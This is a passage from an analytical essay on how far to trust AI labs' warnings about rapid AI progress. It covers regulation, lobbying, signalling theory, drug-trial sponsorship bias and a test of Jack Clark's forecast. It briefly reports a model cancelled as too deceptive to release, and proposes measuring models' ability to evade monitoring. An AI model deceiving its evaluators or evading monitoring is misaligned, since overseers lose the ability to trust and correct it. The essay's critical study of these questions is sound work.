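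Even with honest measurements, it is hard to decide where to set the limit. Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that scores like these can usually show which of two models is better but not how much better it is. A lab could therefore stay just within a limit and still build a model that can do something dangerous.

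Kaplan instead proposed tracking overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would capture much that loss does not, but they would also give labs more to dispute. METR's estimates of acceleration from AECI varied widely depending on how it analysed the data.

Under either proposal, outsiders would need access to the labs. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the shapes of the two published curves can be compared. An evaluator could partly solve this problem by testing every lab's models on the same secret text and scoring them per character, since models divide text into tokens differently. The labs would have to give the evaluator access, which Anthropic has offered to do.

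### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was to blame for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging start-ups. Amodei answered a week later that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense. He added that SB 53, the California law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

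The text of the law supports Amodei. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue figure. Both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A start-up with 20 employees has to do neither, so it is unlikely that Anthropic supported SB 53 to burden small rivals.

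A weaker version of Sacks's charge could still be true. Writing a safety framework costs about the same for a company with $600 million in revenue as for one with $60 billion, so it takes up the largest share of revenue at companies just above the threshold. Start-ups may also worry that states will lower the threshold later. But these advantages for Anthropic are small compared with the harm of making an enemy of the White House, and the company has told investors that its advocacy could bring retaliation.

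Anthropic's support for SB 53 is not strong evidence of sincere concern either, because the law places little burden on the company. Anthropic already published a safety framework, which the law requires. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what the company took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

A slowdown would affect competition much more than these laws do. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and argues that the industry should not police itself. A slowdown's form determines how much it would help the leading lab. Suppose one lab's best model scores 150 on some index and its rival's scores 140. If both may gain only ten points a year, the leader stays ahead indefinitely, but if neither may pass 155, the rival soon catches up.

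Amodei has asked for limits on how fast AI advances, which would suit a company that is ahead, while OpenAI wants limits on how capable AI becomes, which would suit one that is behind. The commercial advantage may be a coincidence, since each proposal also has a safety argument. Slower progress would give researchers time to study each model, and a cap on capability would keep out systems that nobody can understand. Legislators should still ask each company whether it would accept the other's proposal.

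### Laws and political money

The two companies have behaved quite differently when states and Congress considered actual rules:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, a stricter bill vetoed in 2024 | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Endorsed it before it passed | Did not endorse it, and asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead |
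| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Expressed support when the governor signed it, but wanted a federal law | The same |
| Federal law overriding state AI safety laws | Opposes it in most areas | Asked for it in June 2026 |
| Political money | $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour AI safeguards | Brockman is a major donor to Leading the Future, which backs candidates who favour light regulation |

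Brockman's donations to Leading the Future are his own, not OpenAI's. But Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, is also considered a force behind the group. The group targeted Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, so Brockman, OpenAI's president, was funding a campaign against the sponsor of a law that OpenAI said it supported.

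Bores wrote in September that tech companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. Three months earlier, OpenAI had asked for certified outsiders to check the labs' progress towards RSI. The company might prefer one national audit system to many state ones, but a lab that feared losing control of its models would have reason to accept whichever came first. Bores is not a neutral witness, because he was a target of OpenAI's president, but others can check the lobbying records.

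OpenAI's record doesn't fit regulatory capture well, because a company seeking capture would have welcomed more of these rules. It looks more like ordinary corporate resistance to regulation, even though the company's leaders say they want limits. Anthropic's record fits its public warnings better. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei also used the November essay to ask Congress not to weaken companies' liability for the harm they cause, a request that a company interested only in protecting itself would be unlikely to make.

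Anthropic's political spending buys influence over the rules it will have to follow, and the Future of Life Institute objects to this in its statement. Even a company that is sincere about a danger can end up shaping the law to suit itself.

### What the labs have done without waiting

Both companies can publish information, admit inspectors or delay a model without their rivals' permission, and both have done some of this. In September Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. It also admitted METR's staff. But METR disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned outside check of how it divides computing power between capability and safety, so the public has only the company's own account of that split.

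OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and published its loss curve before Anthropic did. Altman and Brockman say it also paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI", though OpenAI did not say what that cost was. If their account is right, the pause is the closest either company has come to slowing down alone, but it followed a summer of security failures that gave OpenAI other reasons to be careful.

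Both companies' leaders went to the White House on 29 September, when six AI firms signed an accord on the safety of superintelligence. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it commits them to internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, though according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the government was considering whether to make it binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Signing put very little burden on the companies, and publicly refusing a president would have hurt them more, so their signatures are almost no evidence of what they believe.

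### Why a conditional offer is cheap, and why it may be right

When a company promises to pause if everyone else does, the expected cost of the promise depends on how likely everyone else is to agree. Suppose a pause would cost the company $20 billion and there is a 2% chance that everyone else will agree. The expected cost is then $400 million, and the company gets the good publicity immediately. If the chance is close to zero, even a company that thinks the danger is imaginary can afford to make the promise.

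In June 2026, a slowdown was unlikely. Nobody had built the systems needed to verify one, and three labs were preparing to sell shares. Chinese labs would also have to take part, and an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treated Anthropic's proposal as a "safety narrative" with commercial considerations behind it. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a pause, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

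But a sincere company might make exactly the same offer. In the situation that game theorists call the prisoner's dilemma, each of two labs can race or slow down. The numbers below are invented scores for how good each outcome is, with the first lab's score before the second's:

| | Second lab slows | Second lab races |
|---|---|---|
| First lab slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First lab races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

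Whatever the second lab does, the first scores higher by racing. The same is true for the second lab, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both slowed down. If one lab promises to slow down alone, the other has no reason to follow. Under an enforceable agreement that each slows only if the other does, the labs can either both slow and get 3 or both race and get 1, so both will choose to slow. This is the best argument for Anthropic's condition. It also explains why verification matters so much, because a lab that could cheat secretly would again score higher by racing.

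People who don't sell AI models have reached similar conclusions. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* proposes that each lab work out how fast it can safely advance and commit to going no faster. It makes an exception for a lab that would otherwise fall behind a "demonstrably less cautious competitor". The proposal is stricter than Anthropic's June condition, because a lab would have to slow down unless it could show that a particular rival was less careful.

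The prisoner's dilemma also makes slowing down alone look more futile than it is. In it, a lab has only two choices, and one that slows down is overtaken. But a lab with a lead of several months could spend some of that time on safety and still be in front. Amodei says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. If that is true, the company already accepts that it can slow down somewhat without waiting for its rivals, and the argument about rivals is only a reason to limit how much.

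## What the cases share, and how to test the next warning

Here are the main cases in order of date, with a short answer to each of the five questions:

| Case | Claim | Evidence shown | Who could check | Speaker's stake | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good's paper, 1965 | Machines will design better machines | An argument | Anyone | Research funding | Still open |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Too risky to release | Selected samples | Few people at first | Fame, no lost sales | OpenAI found little misuse |
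| OpenAI's goal, 2025 | A research intern by September 2026 | Usage figures | Nobody outside | Support for its spending | OpenAI declared success |
| Anthropic's staff survey, February 2026 | Very low risk from automated research | 16 answers | METR | Fewer precautions | METR agreed, but found the evidence inadequate |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | A leap in hacking ability | Benchmarks | Selected outsiders | Publicity, delayed sales | Outside tests supported part of it |
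| Anthropic's essay, June 2026 | RSI could come soon | Internal records and benchmarks | Anyone, in part | Attention before a share sale | METR found faster progress |
| Anthropic's risk report, August 2026 | Speed-up "not yet" twofold | Internal estimates | METR | Fewer precautions | METR called it understated |
| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Labs are gambling with lives | Testimony | Colleagues, in part | Lost shares | Colleagues confirmed the fear |
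| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Too deceptive to release | A description of tests | Nobody outside | Delayed sales | A successor in November |
| Calls for a slowdown, 2026 | AI is advancing too fast | Incidents and training curves | Outsiders, in part | A protected lead or lost growth | No binding limits |
| Anthropic's prospectus, autumn 2026 | Acceleration threshold may be near | Internal forecasts | METR, in part | Share price and lawsuits | Anthropic said it had met it |
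| METR's assessment, November 2026 | Progress about twice as fast | Redacted internal data | METR alone | Future access | Forecasters expected RSI sooner |

OpenAI overstated the danger of GPT-2, while Anthropic's August report understated how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic tended to sound alarming in essays and reassuring in documents that could have restricted its work. A reader who discounted every claim of rapid progress would have judged the essays more accurately but the risk reports less accurately.

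Most of the known errors are in claims that outsiders could examine, probably because nobody could find errors in the others. The lack of known errors in OpenAI's measurements of its research intern is therefore weak evidence that the measurements are right.

Labs also differ in how close they say they are to RSI. The forecasting firm FutureSearch (2026) notes that Google DeepMind lists its thresholds for automating and accelerating machine-learning research as not reached by its model Gemini 4 Argon. If talk of RSI were simply good advertising, DeepMind would have a reason to claim more, although it has less need to impress investors than Anthropic or OpenAI because Google can pay for its research from profits.

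### What a biased speaker can credibly say

Economists use the term cheap talk for statements that the speaker gives up nothing to make and the listener cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when the speaker is biased and both sides know it, the speaker can credibly convey only a range in which the truth lies.

An invented example shows why. Suppose the danger from a model is a number from 0 to 100, all values are equally likely beforehand, and only the lab knows the true one. The public wants to know the true number, but the lab wants the public to believe one 10 points higher. If the public believed exact figures, the lab would add 10 to each. The public would learn to subtract 10, the lab would add more, and the public would soon learn nothing from exact figures.

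Two rough messages can still inform the public. Suppose the lab calls the danger "low" if it is below 30 and "high" if it is above 30, and the public guesses the middle of the range, 15 or 65. When the danger is exactly 30, the lab wants the public to believe 40, which is 25 points from either guess, so either message serves it equally well. At any other level, the accurate message brings the public's guess closer to what the lab wants, so the lab tells the truth.

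A lab with a bias of 5 points could credibly use three messages, but if its bias were 25 points or more, nothing it said would be informative. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, talk can reveal everything if the two sides want the same thing, and reveals nothing if their interests are directly opposed.

Vague phrases such as "soon" or "a significant fraction" may therefore be as much as a lab can credibly convey without evidence. The model also suggests that adding a number does not help if nobody can check it. When OpenAI said its systems were closer to 80% than 20% of the way to an AI researcher, readers learned little more than that OpenAI thought it was well on the way.

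*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk at one end of a range. At the other end, speakers can withhold information but cannot lie. A lab's blog post is usually closer to cheap talk, and a factual statement in a prospectus is closer to the other end.

### When a cost is a signal

A large expense does not by itself show that a speaker is sincere. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explains that a signal can separate two groups only if it costs one group less than the other. In its example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2, but the employer can't tell them apart. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers 0.5, perhaps because the more productive workers find studying easier.

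Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got the education would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 available without it. A more productive worker would keep 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, and so would get the education. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice, and the employer would learn nothing from it.

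The same reasoning applies to the labs. The credits for Project Glasswing would have cost Anthropic the same whether or not it believed its warning about Mythos Preview. OpenAI had less to lose by cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra if it really expected trouble from the model, so the cancellation is better evidence of sincerity, even though less money may have been at stake.

Spence also argued that people apply for jobs too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so they need other signals. Labs issue warnings several times a year and could build such a reputation, but only if somebody tracks whether the warnings prove correct, as Todd has done for forecasts.

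### When silence is a bad sign

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studied a salesman who can hide facts about a product but cannot lie. If disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is hiding something, the buyer will assume the worst about whatever is missing, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

Suppose five labs scored 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on the same safety test, where 5 is best. If they all stay silent, the public assumes that each scored the average, 3, so the labs with 4 and 5 gain by publishing. The remaining labs then average 2, so the lab with 3 publishes too, and after that the lab with 2. Only the lab with 1 stays silent, and everyone can work out its score.

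The lecture slides *Disclosure models* (2025) point out that this reasoning fails if disclosing even good news would hurt the speaker, or if the speaker may have nothing to disclose. Anthropic's redactions from METR's assessment are a good example, because the missing details could have helped its competitors, and because readers cannot tell which result would have been bad news for the company.

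OpenAI had less excuse for leaving out how often its research intern completes tasks that would take a person several days, because rivals would learn very little from one percentage. Readers can reasonably suspect that the figure was unimpressive, unless OpenAI had too few of these tasks to calculate it.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few facts. The salesman picks the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the weakest fact shown. Readers of Anthropic's June essay were in much the same position, and a sceptical reader could have guessed, without opening the system card, that the essay featured the most striking of several tests.

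### What drug trials show about sponsors

Medicine has much better data on how financial interests affect research. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers comparing manufacturer-sponsored drug and device studies with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

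| Outcome | How often in sponsored studies, compared with others | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Results show that the product works | 1.27x | 1.17x to 1.37x |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34x | 1.19x to 1.51x |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37x | 0.64x to 2.93x |
| Conclusions agree with the results | 0.83x | 0.70x to 0.98x |

If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy, low for conclusions, and very low for harms, where the evidence came from only four papers.

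A bias of this size makes a favourable result less informative, but not worthless. Suppose that half of all drugs work, and that independent studies favour 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. A favourable independent study should then raise a reader's belief that a drug works from 50% to 80%. Now suppose, pessimistically, that all the extra favourable results in sponsored studies come from drugs that don't work. Sponsored studies would favour about 47% of those drugs, so a favourable one should still raise the belief from 50% to about 63%:

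0.8 / (0.8 + 0.47) ≈ 63%

All of these figures except the 1.27 are invented, and the true loss of information could be larger or smaller. Some of the difference between sponsored and independent studies might also exist because companies test more promising drugs.

Sponsored studies did no worse on most standard checks of method, and they did better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment. Checking a study's procedures is therefore not enough to find the bias. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence a study, such as framing the question, choosing which results to report and wording the conclusions. Anthropic's February survey, which told staff what answer the company expected, is an example of biased framing.

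Partly independent funding may help. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that 92% of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80% of those with mixed funding. The sample contains only highly cited trials, and researchers may cite favourable trials more often.

The comparison with AI labs fails in several ways. A drug company nearly always wants its product to look effective and safe, but a lab may want its model to look powerful in one document and harmless in another, so no single adjustment can correct for its bias. Cochrane could measure the effect of sponsorship because thousands of independent trials existed. There are hardly any independent measurements of AI's effect on the labs' research, and METR's is the only detailed one for Anthropic. Researchers can repeat a drug trial years later because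 the drug has not changed, but a lab may replace its model before anyone can repeat a measurement. Many warnings about RSI are also forecasts, while drug trials measure what has already happened.

### Six tests for a warning

The five questions describe a warning. The cases and the research on biased speakers suggest six tests for deciding how much to believe it:

1. Did the speaker define the quantity? OpenAI could declare its research intern a success partly because it chose the definition afterwards.
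2. Could the result have come out differently? The lowest answer in Anthropic's February survey covered every chance below 50%.
3. Who chose the data? A lab that picks one test out of several will probably pick the most striking.
4. Does the company say the same thing where a false statement could lead to a lawsuit? Anthropic told investors that Claude was doing more and more of its research, which supports the same claim in its essay.
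5. Has the speaker acted on the warning in a way that would have been a bad bargain for someone who did not believe it? Coxon did when he gave up his shares.
6. Has anyone without a stake reproduced the result? The AI Security Institute did this for part of the claim about Mythos Preview.

A sacrifice by the speaker is evidence of sincerity, but it cannot make up for a missing definition or a lack of independent checks. A warning that fails a test may still be true. For example, a lab may have good commercial reasons to keep its data secret, but outsiders should then change their beliefs less in response to the warning.

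### Jack Clark's 60%

On 4 May 2026, four weeks before Anthropic submitted its draft prospectus, its co-founder Jack Clark published a forecast in his newsletter, *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026). He gave at least a 60% chance that AI research will no longer need people by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance for 2027.

Clark's forecast fails the definition test because his descriptions of the event differ. He first describes it as an AI system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", and later as a frontier model that can train "a successor version of itself". In the same week he spoke to Axios of a system that makes a better version of itself on request. Only the Axios description clearly requires the successor to be better. The first depends on what someone finds plausible, and a model could meet the second by rerunning a training recipe that people had written.

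The difference could matter a great deal when the deadline arrives. More than a month after OpenAI said it had built its research intern, FutureSearch estimated only a 43% chance that the announcement met a strict definition. The main doubt was about what words such as "autonomous" meant.

**A possible failure.** Clark does much better here, because he gave a date and said what a miss would mean. If the event has not happened by the end of 2028, he thinks it will have revealed a fundamental deficiency in the current approach to AI. His two numbers also commit him to a third. If 2027 ends without the event, the chance that it happens in 2028 should be:

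(0.6 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 43%

Unless he had learned something else by then, he would have to lower his forecast from 60% to 43%.

But one outcome could not show whether 60% was the right number. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives slightly less than 30% for full automation of AI research by the same date. If full automation happens by then, the result will favour Clark's forecast over Redwood's by about 2 to 1, and if it doesn't, the result will favour Redwood's by about 1.75 to 1. Neither result would be decisive, so a forecaster's record over many questions is more useful.

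**Choice of data.** The forecast mostly passes this test. Clark chose the evidence himself, but nearly all of it is public, and he included results that count against him. The most relevant comes from PostTrainBench, which measures how well AI agents can improve small language models through further training. The best agents scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions trained by human researchers. Clark also reported that a Gemini model had tried about 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and produced 13 solutions, only one of which the mathematicians involved considered interesting.

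He gave AI's lack of creativity as his reason for not expecting the event in 2027. AI's later successes in mathematics have weakened that reason, though less than they might seem to, because a proof is easier to check than an idea for AI research.

**Statements with legal risk.** The result here is mixed. Anthropic warned investors in November that letting Claude build its successors unsupervised would probably not be safe. That is consistent with Clark's forecast, but the warning includes no date or probability for when Claude could do so. It also makes the forecast harder to score, because if a model could build its successor but Anthropic chose not to let it, Clark might be right and nobody could prove it.

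Clark gave up little by publishing the forecast, and as a co-founder he stood to gain if it excited investors. He did, however, risk the reputation he had built over 455 issues of his newsletter. In the same week, the Anthropic Institute, which he heads, promised to publish more about how AI had sped up the company's work. Anthropic has since done so, but Axios called the institute's agenda "a positioning play". Publishing selected figures is also weak evidence that the company believes the warning, because a company that didn't believe it could publish them just as easily.

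**Reproduction.** Outsiders can confirm most of Clark's benchmark scores, but those who made their own forecasts around that time did not reach his 60%. Redwood Research had almost doubled its estimate, from about 15%, after seeing AI complete software projects that would take a person months. The new estimate was still well below Clark's, partly because models' judgement was poor and improving more slowly than their other abilities. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a 20% chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029, and superforecasters gave 8%. That question was about a different event, and both groups have tended to underestimate AI, so their lower numbers are a reason to be unsure about Clark's 60% but not to dismiss it.

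### How to make the forecast testable

Clark could fix the definition without revealing Anthropic's secrets. For example, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines its milestone for automated coding as the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Nobody would run that experiment, but the definition makes clear how capable the AI has to be.

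In a strict test of whether a model can train its successor, people could give the model one written instruction and a fixed amount of computing power. They would be allowed to repair broken hardware but not to make research decisions, and an outside evaluator would read a log of everything they did. After training, the evaluator would compare the successor with its parent on tests that neither the model nor the company had seen.

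The successor should also beat a second model that the company trains with its existing method and the same amount of computing power. Otherwise, the AI could pass just by running a training process that people had designed, with the improvement coming from additional computing power.

A lab might refuse to run this test on its best model because of the danger or the cost. But Clark expects a proof of concept on less advanced models "within a year or two", so by May 2028. Universities could run a version of the test on small models and publish everything. Clark could also say now how far he would lower his 60% if the best agents were still well below the human score on PostTrainBench at the end of 2027.
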